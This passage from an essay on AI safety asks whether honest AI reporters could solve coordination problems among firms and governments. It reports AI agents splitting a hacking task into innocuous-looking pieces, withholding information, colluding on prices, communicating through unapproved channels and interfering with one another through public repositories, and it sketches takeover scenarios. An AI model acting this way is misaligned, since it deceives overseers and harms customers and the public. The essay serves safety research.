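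| Colluding auditors | The factory's system and the auditors' systems | The owners of each | The factory's owner, the audit firm and regulators | Both owners can learn of the fraud, but outsiders may not | One honest side may expose it, unless its owner gains from silence |
| City with false communications | The defenders' planning system, and perhaps the enemy's | Each side's own commanders | The defenders' commanders, before the battle | The defenders reject the plan | The defenders are safe from this plan if their own system is honest |
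| Seizure of the sensors | Systems that build the sensors or plan to attack them | Their owners | Everyone who owns sensors or datacentres | Builders reject weak designs | Some owners get a believable warning but can't repair other people's sensors |
| Production Web | Perhaps no single system | Each board, and governments with a legal right | Governments, or many companies together | Every board can learn of the danger but still needs an agreement | Careful companies lose business to the others |

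The client and the commander are the likely victims and can act alone, so each gains from an honest reporter even if nobody else has one. Honest reporting would therefore probably spread quickly in personal finance and defence. A board in the Production Web gains much less, because it bears all the losses from acting on a warning while everyone shares the benefit.

### Knowledge split among firms

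A reporter can reveal only what its own predictor has inferred. In an invented example, four firms supply a new factory, and no firm's predictor has inferred what the factory will build. One firm makes silent motors, another makes chips that recognise faces, a third makes capsules that open on impact, and a fourth makes batteries that last for a single short flight. Each order could have an innocent explanation.

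Suppose the chance that a factory like this makes weapons is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Each unusual requirement is six times as likely at a weapons factory as at one that makes something else. If the four requirements are independent, each multiplies the odds by six.

| Number of clues known | Odds that the factory makes weapons | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 6 to 99 | 6% |
| 2 | 36 to 99 | 27% |
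| 3 | 216 to 99 | 69% |
| 4 | 1,296 to 99 | 93% |

Each supplier's reporter honestly reports 6%, and nobody cancels an order. A regulator who averages the four answers also gets 6%. Combining them correctly gives 93%, but only because they rest on separate evidence. If all four suppliers had noticed only the same odd delivery address, 6% would be correct. The regulator therefore has to ask for the evidence behind each answer as well as the answer itself.

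If somebody designed the weapon, the factory's own system probably contains information about its purpose, and one honest answer from that system would settle the matter. But harm can also build up without anyone designing it. If 200 firms pump water from the same underground source and each forecasts only its own well, there may be no model that contains the date when the water runs out.

Attackers already hide the purpose of a task by splitting it up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hackers GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to break their work into harmless-looking pieces, then had other Claude agents carry them out. An agent given one piece might honestly have seen nothing wrong. The foundation warns that a group of AI systems may lack the safety properties of its members. But in this case the system that divided the work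 had seen the larger task, so an honest reporter attached to it could have been very useful.

Psychologists have studied a similar difficulty in groups of people. In a "hidden profile" task, only the group's combined information favours the right choice. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), research covering 65 studies found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone had than on facts only one member had. These groups were far less likely to find the right choice than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

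Groups of language models have the same difficulty, though not necessarily for the same reasons. HiddenBench, a test described in *Consilience* (2026), has 65 tasks in which each agent gets some shared information and a private clue, and the group must discuss them before deciding. *Consilience* describes existing methods for such discussions as only partial solutions. In an Anthropic study summarised in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), groups of Claude agents scored between 17% and about 85% accuracy on a hidden-profile task, depending on the model.

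Groups of the better models can often combine their clues, at least in a small test. But agents don't always share what they know. Yadav (2026) studied agents that had to maximise the whole group's revenue, where one agent needed information from another. Some agents withheld or delayed the information, even though sending it made no difference to their own payoff.

An honest reporter could reveal what such an agent had kept back if somebody knew which agent to ask. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* also points out that groups coordinate better when members know who has which expertise. A regulator would need something like a directory of what every firm's models know, even as the economy kept producing new kinds of firm.

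### Answers that belong to the firm

The owner of a reporter may not want anyone else to hear its answers, sometimes for respectable reasons such as protecting trade secrets. An owner can also avoid awkward answers by never asking. For example, a director might not ask about the drinking water so that no one can accuse them of ignoring the answer.

Silence would be more suspicious if every firm had an honest reporter. Suppose that 5 of 100 firms have something to hide. If all 100 have reporters and the 95 with nothing to hide publish the answers, everyone can see which 5 are hiding something. If only 40 firms have reporters, including 2 of the 5 with something to hide, then 38 firms publish and 62 stay silent, most of them because they have no reporter. Only 8% of the silent firms are hiding anything, so a regulator can infer very little from silence.

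Governments could require every firm to answer a fixed list of questions. Inspectors would then have to make sure each firm had connected the reporter to the model it actually uses, not to a better-behaved copy. A country that asked fewer questions might also attract more business, as countries with looser rules do in Critch's story.

Firms could also use honest reporters to support harmful agreements. The vending-machine agents that agreed on a price and then undercut each other had no way to check a promise before relying on it. If each could have questioned the other's reporter, their cartel might have lasted and customers would have paid more.

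### What honesty costs

An honest system might cost little more to run than an unsafe one, as ARC hopes, but proving its honesty to others may cost extra. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for an economy of AI agents, warns that strict safety certification could make agents slower and more expensive to run, and so lose out to less regulated ones. The paper acknowledges that its design doesn't yet model this problem.

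Even if honest reporting were free, an owner who hears the truth may have to give something up. In the invented scoring from earlier sections, a forged record scores 10 and an honest plan scores 6. A firm that rejects forgeries will therefore report lower profits than a rival that doesn't ask about them, and investors who see only the reports will prefer the rival. This disadvantage could largely disappear if every firm adopted honest reporting and investors insisted on seeing the answers. Critch notes that industries have sometimes raced to the top, or to the middle, on safety standards, and investors who could compare honest answers might push firms in that direction.

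Real profits from harming other people are harder to deal with. If a factory makes more money by draining a water source it shares with a town, its honest reporter will confirm that the plan is profitable.

### True warnings without an agreement to stop

Suppose 20 companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, so the total risk is 20%. Each company's owners value certain survival at 100 more than certain death, and their profits from carrying on at 5. If one company stops alone, its owners gain 1 from the lower risk and lose 5 in profits. If all 20 stop, the owners of each company gain 20 and lose 5. Even if honest reporters gave every board these figures, each board would still do better by carrying on, whatever the others did.

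Having fewer decision-makers would change the result. If two governments controlled ten companies each, either government could stop its own companies and gain 10 for their owners, at a cost of 5. It would have a reason to stop them even if the other government didn't do the same. But the example leaves out what the other country might do with its lead, which is the main reason nobody stops in Christiano's story.

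Honest AI advisers could still make an agreement far easier to reach. The bargain between governments that Shulman thought feasible depends on such advisers, and honest reporting would provide them. Leaders can ask whether they will be alive in ten years without learning any unfamiliar concepts. Each government could ask its own system, so neither would have to trust the other's scientists about the danger. If the governments also let each other's inspectors question some of their systems, both could check for hidden datacentres.

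One reader of Critch's post asked why an automated chief executive would only warn its board and not also approach other companies with a way to coordinate. Fairly well-aligned systems might then develop the bargaining methods that Critch wants people to research now. Shulman was also sceptical of technical research on groups of AI systems, because aligned systems could do that research once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

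This reply seems strong when a few governments hold most of the power and the warning comes early. It is weaker late in the Production Web, when a shutdown is no longer practical. The automated executive also does much more than ELK requires. A reporter has to answer questions truthfully, but it doesn't have to volunteer a warning, draft a treaty or bargain well. And letting a rival's inspectors question a military system gives them access to some of a country's best-kept secrets.

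### What multi-agent research offers

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between agents with different goals. They also warn of collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

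Honest reporting should help most with miscoordination, because agents with the same goal have little reason to ignore what they learn from each other. It would expose collusion if the right person asked. It would help with conflict when the two sides disagree about facts, but much less when they want different things.

Several of the research directions that Hammond and colleagues list could be combined with honest reporters.

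| Remaining problem | Research direction | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge split among firms | Information design: arranging who learns what | Separate clues reach somebody who can combine them |
| Answers that firms hide | Monitoring that preserves privacy | Regulators check an answer without learning trade secrets |
| The cost of honesty | Peer incentives: agents reward or penalise one another | Honest firms lose less by dealing fairly |
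| No agreement to stop | Mutual transparency, and limits on binding commitments | Each side can check a promise, and fewer threats are automatic |

These are mostly starting points. For example, researchers have yet to scale up peer incentives to the most advanced models. Hammond and colleagues also complain that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon deal with one another. Tests on groups can reveal problems that tests on one system miss. The Anthropic study found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so one bad decision can repeat across many of them. If an economy relied on one reporter design, that design's mistakes might likewise repeat across the economy.

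Other researchers want to control the market in which AI agents trade. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that very general abilities may first appear in groups of cooperating agents rather than in any single agent. They propose "sandbox" economies, partly or completely closed off from the ordinary economy, in which agents trade under rules that include audits, reputations and human oversight. This could help when knowledge is split among firms, because the market's operator would see orders from many firms and could notice four odd orders going to the same factory.

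*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents in such a market could use their own currency, so that a crash there would be less likely to spread. It accepts that a completely closed market would be useless, since agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. In Critch's story, however, a separate digital currency leaves regulators without a paper trail. So such a currency would be safer only if overseers could read its records.

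Agents would also have to keep their dealings inside the market. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, agents in many of the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 communicated through unapproved channels. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute found separate runs of the same model coordinating and interfering with one another through public code repositories.
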